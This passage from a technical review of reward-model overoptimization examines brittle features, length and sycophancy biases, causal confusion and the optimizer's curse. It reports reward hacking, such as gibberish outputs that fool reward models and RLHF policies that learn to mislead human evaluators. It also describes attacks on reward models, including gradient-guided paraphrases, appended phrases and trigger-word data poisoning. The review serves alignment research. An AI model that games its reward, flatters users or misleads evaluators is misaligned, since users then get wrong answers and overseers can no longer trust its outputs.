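with both rewards measured in standard deviations. Take r = 0.8 and g = 1. At a chi-squared divergence of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. At 5, it could fall by 0.4. The expression resembles the one Goh derived for linear image features, a correlation minus a penalty that grows with the allowed change. In Goh's version, however, the attacker moves the input, while here the uncertainty is about what the true reward is.

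### Whatever the optimizer can reach

The guarantee covers only outputs that the original model could produce. For any other output, Liu and colleagues note, the true reward could be arbitrarily low despite the correlation. If the allowed changes included every possible string of text, almost any feature would count as brittle. Nakkiran raises a similar objection to the image definition, that one can always construct a function that matches a good feature on the data and reverses just outside it.

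The remaining candidate avoids this by allowing only what a particular optimizer finds, which can still be very far from ordinary text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search beyond natural language. In two versions of the attack, a leading reward model gave its non-linguistic outputs average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's reference answers.

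If brittleness is defined by what an optimizer can reach, it depends on both the feature and the optimizer. A feature might still predict quality under best-of-16 but fail under a long run of reinforcement learning, and the only way to be sure is to do the run. What the optimizer can reach determines which exploits appear in practice, but it is a poor test of their cause because it groups features that stopped predicting quality with scores that were never based on any feature of the training data. Meaning-preserving edits are a cleaner test because they come closest to changing the feature while holding quality fixed.

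### Two ways for a feature to break

Edits that preserve meaning can't reveal every kind of brittleness, though. Some features are brittle because they can change while quality stays the same, as with the boxed answers, and others because their link with quality weakens at large values. For example, adding relevant facts may improve a short answer, but an answer with two hundred of them can be worse than one with ten. An edit that preserves the meaning of an ordinary answer can't add that many facts, so a reward model could pass every test in *reWordBench* and still fail in this way.

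Length can fail as a predictor of quality in either way, so Gao and colleagues could use it to illustrate both causal and extremal Goodhart. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that reward model scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. If quality levels off at the same point, the reward model is scoring length correctly. Length is exploitable only if the score keeps rising after quality stops improving.

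The image definition was written for features that an attacker can change without changing the class, but the two kinds of brittleness can occur together even in images. By Goh's formula, an attacker with budget ε can shift a linear feature by ε/s standard deviations, where s is the feature's natural spread. If ε is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the attacker can shift the feature by five standard deviations, far outside its familiar range, while the image still looks the same.

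### The preference-instability study

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply the 2019 definition to reward models. It attributes unstable preferences to "unstable features", which predict preferences but stop doing so when the text is edited without changing its meaning. The paper tests four reward models, starting from pairs that each model ranked correctly.

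The paraphrase test used the reward model's gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affected the score gap. GPT-4o then reworded the text at those places, and the process repeated until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. The appended-phrase test added a warning to the better response, such as that it might be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one. It tried up to five such pairs of phrases, stopping at the first that flipped the ranking.

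They examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features. Most are zero, so each feature tends to represent one recognizable concept. They averaged the features over each response, took the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair, and trained a small classifier on the result to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. They trained a matching classifier on the raw activations. They also tried two repairs. One suppresses the 200 features that increase most under the alterations, and the other uses all the features to learn a correction to the score.

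The table gives the results for one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on Anthropic's comparisons about harmlessness.

| Result | Paraphrase | Appended phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings that the test flipped | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Detection accuracy, raw activations | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Detection accuracy, sparse features | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Sparse features, rewriter or phrases not used in training | 72.5% | 83.1% |
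| Flipped rankings restored by suppressing features | 29.5% | 25.2% |
| Flipped rankings restored by the learned correction | 20.5% | 81.3% |

These flips are common enough to matter, although some of the edits only loosely preserve meaning. A reader could reasonably rate an answer lower if it ends by warning that it may be misleading. One published paraphrase turns a sober remark about using alcohol to cope with stress into a breezy one that opens with "Wow". The search continues until the ranking flips, so it tends to select rewrites that drift like this.

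Part of the detection result of 94.6% against 50.9% seems to come from recognizing GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewriting instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%, still well above the 53.5% from raw activations. The averaging may also favor the sparse features. The autoencoder processes each token before the averaging, whereas the raw activations go straight into the average, which can blur what happened at single words.

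None of this shows that the unstable features were useful. The formal definition counts a feature as unstable if its average absolute difference between the two responses shifts by more than a threshold when the researchers alter the pair, regardless of which response people preferred. Absolute differences need not pick out useful features, although the paper argues that they naturally do. If a feature is one unit higher in the preferred response half the time and one unit lower the other half, its average absolute difference is 1 and its usefulness is zero. Testing whether the unstable features were useful would require measuring E[s · D] for each one on fresh, unaltered comparisons.

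The repairs are weak indirect evidence that the flagged features were predictive. Suppressing those features lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 100% to about 85%, as one would expect if they had carried real information. But in a control on another of the four models, suppressing 200 random features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 86.7% compared with 84.8% for the flagged ones. Suppressing random features also corrected nearly as many paraphrase flips, 34.8% compared with 35.4%. For paraphrases, the study therefore hasn't isolated a set of features responsible for the flips, let alone shown that they were predictive. For appended phrases, the method probably did find something specific, since suppressing the flagged features corrected 50.4% of flips, compared with 27.0% for random ones.

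One control in the study uses a feature known to be useful because it was planted. The model was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned so that a trigger word in the prompt reversed the preference. The trigger alone is not useful for comparing two responses, since both share the prompt, but a feature such as "harmful, when the trigger is present" does predict the poisoned labels. Inserting the trigger flipped 92.5% of correct rankings. Suppressing the flagged features restored 95.1% of those, compared with 14.1% for random features. So the method can locate a brittle feature that is predictive, at least when the feature is artificial and sharply defined. For the natural flips, the study assumes that the features involved are predictive.

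### Evidence about a class and evidence about approval

A brittle feature that predicts an image's class is evidence about that class, while one that predicts approval need not be part of what people value. This seems to be a serious gap in the analogy between image classifiers and reward models, but locating it takes care, because in both cases a feature can be evidence of something without being part of it. A green background is not part of being a frog, but it is evidence of one. A confident tone may similarly be evidence of accuracy, if people who know the answer tend to write more confidently.

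The more important difference is that annotators can see length, tone and layout, so these can sway their choice directly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the result as attributes that predict labels without tracking the quality of the response. The brittle pixel patterns of the 2019 experiments were invisible to people, so they can't have influenced whoever labelled the photographs.

There is good evidence that a feature can predict human approval without tracking correctness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated answers and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted how annotators judged errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering setups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely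 improved. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers than before. These results don't identify which features the models learned, but whatever they learned did predict approval.

Whether such a feature counts as brittle depends on whether the allowed changes hold quality or approval fixed. Making an answer more assertive without altering its claims doesn't make it more accurate or informative, so assertiveness stops being a reliable sign of quality. It still predicts approval, though, because annotators prefer the more assertive version. Experiments with a gold reward model can't separate quality from approval, because they use the gold reward as a proxy for both.

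## Correlations in preference data and what reward models make of them

Assertiveness can win approval without indicating accuracy, so a single correlation is not enough to describe a feature. A full description requires three measurements: how well the feature predicted the choices in the training comparisons, how well it predicts careful human judgment, and how much the reward model rewards it. If the reward matches the training choices but careful judges disagree with both, the labels are the problem. The problem arose in learning if the reward model favors the feature more than the training choices justify. Few studies take all three measurements on the same data, so evidence from several studies has to be combined.

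### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared three datasets: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues in which the generating prompt determines the better response (RLCD). Always picking the longer response matches the label in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, so being the longer response has a usefulness of only 0.11, 0.19 and 0.26. Yet within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the scores of reward models trained on these datasets had an average correlation with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

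Some of that gap would appear even in a model that gave length the right weight, because labels are noisy and scores are not. The WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of the labels in its evaluation data, which is a correlation of 0.23. If its rankings captured everything that length can predict about the labels, they should correlate with length at about 0.11/0.23, or 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for Stack and 0.4 for RLCD. The observed correlations are higher for all three, so the models probably overweight length, but by much less than a jump from 0.11 to 0.72 suggests. The comparison is rough, since the calculated correlations describe rankings of pairs and the observed ones describe scores on a model's own outputs.

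Reinforcement learning against these reward models produced longer answers in every setting. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the rise in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with the real reward model. The researchers acknowledge that these judges may themselves favor longer answers.

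### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, including agreeing with their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines a possible source of it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd-workers' comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the crowd-workers' choices from these comparisons. The regression got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

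The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same data, scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction for 95% of 266 common misconceptions. This probably overstates the bias, because each sycophantic answer was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

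Agreeing with the user is often right, and the 2023 regression did not account for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed the user's claim and, separately, whether the claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time. It also won 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers, but only 52% in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries.

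The breakdown by validity matters more than these totals. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than rejected.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

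On valid factual claims, all three groups favored agreement, as they should. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored it even more strongly, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not have a general preference for flattery. The researchers did not train a reward model on these labels, so their audit provides only the first of the three measurements.

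### Formatting, jargon and tone

Responses in natural pairs differ in many ways at once, so how often responses with lists win doesn't show what the lists contributed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated features with the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, producing pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three human judgments were collected on each of 100 pairs, with written justifications, and the majority was taken. The researchers then ran four reward models on such pairs. All four had been trained on the same set of comparisons, Skywork, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs to see which features the preferred responses had.

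The table combines these results with the earlier ones. Unless otherwise noted, each percentage is how often the response with more of the feature won, with ties excluded in the human columns.

| Feature and training data | Training comparisons | Careful human judgment | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, WebGPT | 55.7% | No matching figure | Correlation of 0.72 with score |
| Length, Skywork | Correlation close to that of careful judges | 33.7% | 60.1% |
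| Agreement, HH-RLHF | 59% | Usually prefer an explained correction | 45% on the hardest misconceptions |
| Agreement, Skywork | Correlation close to that of careful judges | About 50% | Slightly below the human rate |
| List formatting, Skywork | 65.5% | About the same as the reward model | 89.5% |
| Jargon, Skywork | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Confident tone | No matching figure | Annotators prefer it, even without added accuracy | Indirect evidence only |

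An increase from left to right is not always exaggeration, because a reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, however small the difference in score. Suppose people choose the version with a list 60% of the time when nothing else differs. A model that learned this preference exactly would score the list about 0.4 points higher in every such pair, and so would rank it first 100% of the time. The reward models' 89.5% for lists could therefore reflect a modest and accurate weight, and the human majority preferred lists just as often.

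The reward models' preference for length is harder to justify, because they usually favored the longer version in the rewritten pairs, while the human majority usually favored the shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with the labels in the Skywork sample about as it did with human judgments of those pairs, so the models' preference seems to come from something other than a simple imbalance in the labels.

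The models did not exaggerate the preference for jargon in the training data. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the training comparisons in which only one response used it, and the models preferred the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time. Jargon did much worse in the careful judgments, winning only 20.9% of the time. One likely reason is that technical terms accompany expertise in ordinary responses, while the rewriting added the terms without the expertise. The models failed to learn that people dislike unnecessary jargon because the training comparisons contained little evidence of this.

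Averaged over all five features, the correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs differ, so on these pairs the models reversed a human preference more than they magnified one. The results also vary by feature. On agreement, for example, the reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did overall, but differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Language models used as judges did worse, choosing the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

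Evidence on confident tone is more limited. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ordinary reinforcement learning against a strong reward model left the policy's expressed confidence unchanged. When the researchers added a length penalty, answers became shorter and more confident, and accuracy on trivia questions fell. They think the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence, which fits a reward model that gives higher scores for both. But shorter answers also have less room for qualifications, so the result doesn't measure how much confidence raises the score.

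### SEAL: estimating weights from scores

Rewriting tests one feature at a time. Regression estimates the contribution of many features at once from ordinary text. This is the method of Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, who applied it to all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for the presence or absence of 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted

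score = prompt effect + Σ β · (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not) + error.

The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common. Each β, called the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other marked features stay the same.

They compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained only on three other datasets, mostly about the quality of answers and summaries, and the other was also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points (scores run from about −8 to 7), while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF thus mostly had the intended effect, though the model still rewarded eloquence. The second version also ranked the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, compared with 43% for the first.

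A regression on existing text can still credit a feature with the effect of something correlated with it. As a check, Revel and colleagues had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking would flip rose by 13% if the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% if the rejected one became more positive. The effects are small, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some feature labels change when a different language model assigns them.

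An imprint alone cannot show whether a weight is too large, because it describes the reward model and not the labels. The regression by Sharma and colleagues describes the labels. Running both regressions with the same features on the same comparisons would directly test whether the reward model had amplified a feature, because an amplified feature would have a larger weight in the scores than in the labels.

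### How a feature gains too much weight

Features such as length, headings and an authoritative tone have an advantage from the start because a network can detect them more readily than it can check a proof. Wang and colleagues describe tone and formatting as cues of this kind that had regularly won approval. To look for the effect, Singhal and colleagues recorded how far each preferred response outscored its rival throughout training. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from them. The longer response was the preferred one in most of the pairs the model confidently ranked correctly, while the shorter response was preferred in the overwhelming majority of those it confidently got wrong. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a minority of easy, length-biased pairs may have disproportionately influenced the model.

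Two further experiments in the same paper test this explanation, with mixed results. Training only on the low-confidence pairs, about half the data, reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Balancing the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation on both datasets, but on RLCD it remained at 0.62. Label imbalance can't have been the main cause on RLCD, and the model may have been rewarding something else that tends to make responses longer.

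That possibility is an example of confounding, where two features occur together so often that the data cannot show which one annotators approved of. For example, suppose annotators always choose the correct response, users are right 90% of the time, and exactly one response in each pair agrees with the user. The agreeing response then wins 90% of comparisons, giving agreement a usefulness of 0.8, even though no annotator chose a response because it agreed with the user. A network that detects agreement more easily than correctness can get most of the labels right by relying on agreement, but it will then score agreeing responses higher even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this risk in datasets where most of the users' claims are valid.

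A reward model's preferences may also come from the language model it is built on, which already represents length, style and tone. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model can inherit and amplify such signals. This would help explain the Skywork models' preference for length, although the argument does not establish that inheritance is the cause.

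### Causal confusion with correct labels

Simulated robotics provides the cleanest evidence that learning alone can produce these errors, because the true reward is known exactly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated preferences from the true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained a simulated robot to maximize the reward model's output. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a good outcome instead of the cause itself.

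| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when optimizing the learned reward | Success when optimizing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so poor optimization did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the failing robot had a learned reward of 277 and the successful one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

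The feeding robot failed because its training data varied too little. Nearly every recorded attempt approached the person's mouth from the front. Along that path, the spoon's distance from the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth fall together, and lower values of both go with better feeding. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed position. Distance reaches its minimum at the mouth, but signed position keeps falling beyond it, so the optimized robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since both measures fit them equally well, but attempts that overshot the mouth would have shown which measure was correct.

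Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. It learned to reward speed in one joint, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed such inputs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to the resulting behavior, and even reward models with over 99% accuracy sometimes produced bad behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, calls the problem reward confusion.

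### Amplification by the optimizer

Optimization can make a feature much more common even if the reward model weighs it accurately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes optimization separately from reward learning. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores every agreeing response one point higher than every correction. With this same reward model, the ideal optimized model agrees 40% of the time when the KL penalty β is 1, and 65% of the time when β is 0.5.

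In general, the optimized model's rate of agreement differs from the original rate by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/M,

where p is the original rate, M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and M is the average over all responses. When the original model almost never agrees with false claims, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the change is usually small. Under weak optimization, the direction depends only on which kind of response has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a lower average. An audit that compares only average scores could therefore miss the problem.

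Sycophantic output is weak evidence that a reward model overweights agreement, because both reward learning and optimization can amplify a feature. Sharma and colleagues found that optimization does not always increase sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling against the Claude 2 reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common than in the starting model, though sampling against a version of the reward model prompted to value truthfulness reduced them further.

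### Correlation with the labels and correlation with the goal

The feeding robot's labels were all correct. Signed position correlated with better feeding over the range of the data, so it predicted both the label and the goal. With human labels, a feature may predict the label but not the goal, because it misled the annotators.

The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral and interpersonal claims look like such a case. If the grader judged validity correctly, agreeing was the wrong response, yet voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. As with the GPT-4o update, an optimizer could exploit even a reward model that predicted those votes accurately.

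Voters may enjoy hearing that they are right, but people can also mislabel answers without that motive. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers, who had no internet access, a sycophantic answer and a helpful correction to someone else's misconception. The crowd-workers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had no stake in the belief, so when they chose the sycophantic answer, the likelier reason is that it persuaded them.

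On hard questions, persuasiveness helps predict the annotator's choice but may never have helped predict the truth. If so, optimization can exploit persuasiveness without first breaking its correlation with the truth, because the training data contained no such correlation.

The remedies also differ. Confounded features require comparisons in which they vary separately, such as conversations in which the user is wrong. If the annotators themselves are misled, collecting more of their comparisons only makes the reward model learn the error more precisely. Different annotators or instructions might help. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that who judges, and how, can change the sign of a correlation, but the two datasets also contain different conversations, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators.

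It is often unclear which problem a disagreement reflects. Revel and colleagues count a reward model as resisting alignment whenever it contradicts a human label. But on the pairs where the model contradicted the label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human in only 34% of the cases where it had a preference. Some of those labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a bias. An independent check can settle disagreements about factual claims, but for a preference such as lists over prose, there may be nothing to check beyond what readers prefer on reflection.

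## Regressional failure: selecting for error within the familiar range

Responses optimized against a reward model can be worse than their scores suggest, even if the model has no bias toward length or flattery. Regressional Goodhart needs only random error in the scores, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. It happens even when the optimized responses come from the same distribution as the training data and every correlation in those data still holds.

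### Quality plus noise

The simplest model, which Manheim and Garrabrant use, is a score M that equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that G is normal too, that the noise is independent of it, and that both have mean zero. For jointly normal quantities, the average of G given M lies on a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of M. The independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is simply Var(G), so

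E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If quality has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, the slope is 1/4, so a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected noise of 3. Gao and colleagues describe this as splitting optimization power between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. They also prove that the formula holds approximately for noise that isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

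The slope is never negative, so stronger selection always brings better responses, but it also widens the gap between score and quality. With these variances, best-of-16 picks a response with an expected score of 3.53 and an expected quality of 0.88, while best-of-1,000 gives 6.48 and 1.62. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the gap has no upper limit when the error is normal. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore not enough to show overoptimization. Gao and colleagues did see the gold reward fall, and concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure was occurring.

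Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows the same effect. The ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by e^(M/β), which equals e^(G/β) times e^(noise/β). Since the noise is independent, the distribution of G changes exactly as if G had been the reward. When G and the noise are normally distributed, average quality rises by Var(G)/β with or without noise. But the noise raises the KL divergence to (Var(G) + Var(noise))/(2β²), which in this example is four times its value without noise. At equal KL divergence, the noisy score therefore yields half the gain in quality.

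### Scores that already allow for their error

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided. This is true of the lost quality, since selecting on an imperfect score always gains less than selecting on the goal, but a calibrated score avoids the disappointment. A score is calibrated if it equals the correct conditional expectation of the goal, so that responses scoring s have an average quality of s, for every s. Suppose we draw n responses from the same distribution and keep the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the scores, and the other responses' scores carry no further information about the winner's quality, so its expected quality equals its score, however large n is.

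For example, suppose quality and length are both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.5. A response of length L then has an expected quality of 0.5 × L, so 0.5 × length is a calibrated score. The longest of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean length. The table compares the calibrated score with several others.

| Score used to pick the best of 16 | Correlation with quality | Expected score | Expected quality |
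|---|---|---|---|
| Quality itself | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 × length | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Length, unscaled | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Quality plus noise of variance 3 | 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| Quality plus noise of variance 3, divided by 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Selecting on any of the four imperfect scores yields equally good responses, because with normal variables the gain depends only on the correlation. The size of the gap depends on the scale of the score. A reward model that scored responses at 0.5 × length would be crude, and it would fail any test that padded an answer without changing its meaning. But best-of-16 against it produces no exploit, because each additional point of score comes with an additional point of expected quality. A real but imperfect feature causes no gap if its weight is right and the optimizer selects among responses of ordinary length instead of padding them.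 The gap appears when the weight is too large, as in the row for unscaled length. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied probably had this problem, at least to some degree.

Dividing every score by 4 doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as making β four times larger. When some scores are noisier than others, adjusting each score for its noise can also change the ranking. For example, if quality has variance 1, a response that scores 3 with noise of variance 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with noise of variance 0.5 has an expected quality of 1.33. The lower-scoring response is therefore the better choice.

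Gao and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores by a single factor, fitted to the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs. This should remove much of the average overstatement on ordinary responses, but it can't correct errors that are larger for some kinds of response than for others.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same problem the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero whatever the option's true value, the highest estimate is too high on average. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, it exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average excess is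 1.54 standard deviations.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's must average zero or more.

The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are equally good. When they differ, the best one is chosen more often on merit, and its estimate is unbiased. But the expected disappointment shrinks more slowly as the gaps between options grow than the original article reported. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), when three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen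 73% of the time.

Errors that the options share cause less harm in selection. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors are always identical, the average overestimate is zero. When a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

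Calibration protects someone who chooses by the estimate from disappointment, but unbiasedness doesn't. An unbiased estimate is right on average among responses with the same true quality, and a calibrated one is right on average among responses with the same estimate. Quality plus noise is unbiased but not calibrated. The score 0.5 × length is calibrated but not unbiased, because responses of quality 2 have an average length of 1 and so an average score of only 0.5.

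Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, which is calibrated by construction if the assumed distributions are right. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions come from. Someone who thinks the noise has variance 1 when it has variance 3, for example, will divide scores by 2 instead of 4, and will expect a quality of 1.77 from best-of-16 when the correct figure is 0.88. A partial answer is to estimate the prior from the options as a group. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this, and according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later used it. If developers know the noise variance, perhaps from having several people rate the same responses, they can subtract it from the variance of the scores to get the variance of quality.

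*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats overoptimization in best-of-n as a winner's curse, a close relative of the optimizer's curse. It defines a "hacking threshold" beyond which further optimization distorts the output without increasing true reward. The normal model has no such threshold, because a larger n always improves expected quality a little. A threshold requires either a different kind of error or a limit on how far quality can improve.

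### Errors in estimated weights

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors aren't random in the way a careless rater's are. But errors in its learned weights act like noise across responses. Suppose that quality is a weighted sum of k independent standard normal features with true weights w, and that training on a finite sample adds an independent error of mean zero and variance v to each weight. When k is large, the slope of quality on score is approximately

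Σw² / (Σw² + k · v).

This is the shrinkage formula with k · v as the noise variance. If there are 100 features whose squared true weights sum to 1, and each learned weight is off by about 0.1, these small errors together contribute as much variance as quality does, and the slope is 1/2. Best-of-16 then picks a response with an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25.

Selection raises each feature in proportion to its learned weight. The reward model may put weight on features that don't affect quality, and too much weight on features that do. Both errors raise the score without raising quality, and both enter the formula in the same way. Unlike a rater's random mistakes, they are the same from one prompt to the next, so optimization pushes responses in the same direction on every prompt.

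If weight errors are the main source of noise, more comparisons should help by reducing v. Gao and colleagues did find that more data gave higher gold scores and less Goodharting. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance.

### Noise with heavy tails

Quality keeps rising under normal noise because large normal errors are rare. A normal variable that exceeds four standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of also exceeding five. Some error is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, if the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of also being above 5.

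Suppose half of all responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. A developer keeps only those that score at least t. A bad response needs noise of at least t to pass, and a good one needs at least t − 1. The table shows the share of kept responses that are good under three kinds of independent noise.

| Threshold t | Normal, variance 1 | Exponential, rate 1 | Power law, 1/x³ |
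|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73.1% | 57.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73.1% | 50.8% |

Under normal noise, the extra point that a bad response needs becomes harder to get as the threshold rises. Under exponential noise, it is equally hard to get at every threshold, so stricter selection stops helping but does no harm. Under power-law noise, a response that received 99 points of noise could easily have received 100, so at high thresholds selection hardly distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and the share of good responses falls back toward the original half.

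In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found the same patterns for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the expected goal rises and then levels off, while with power-law error it rises, falls sharply and ends where it began. They warn that with power-law error, safely selecting the top 1% could require a correlation of 0.99995 between score and goal.

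El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly track the correlation between score and goal among the selected options. This can make normal noise look worse than it is, because the correlation falls toward zero even when the noise is normal. The options that survive strict selection have nearly equal scores, so differences in score explain little of the remaining variation in quality. But the slope in the shrinkage formula hasn't changed, and expected quality still rises as selection gets stricter.

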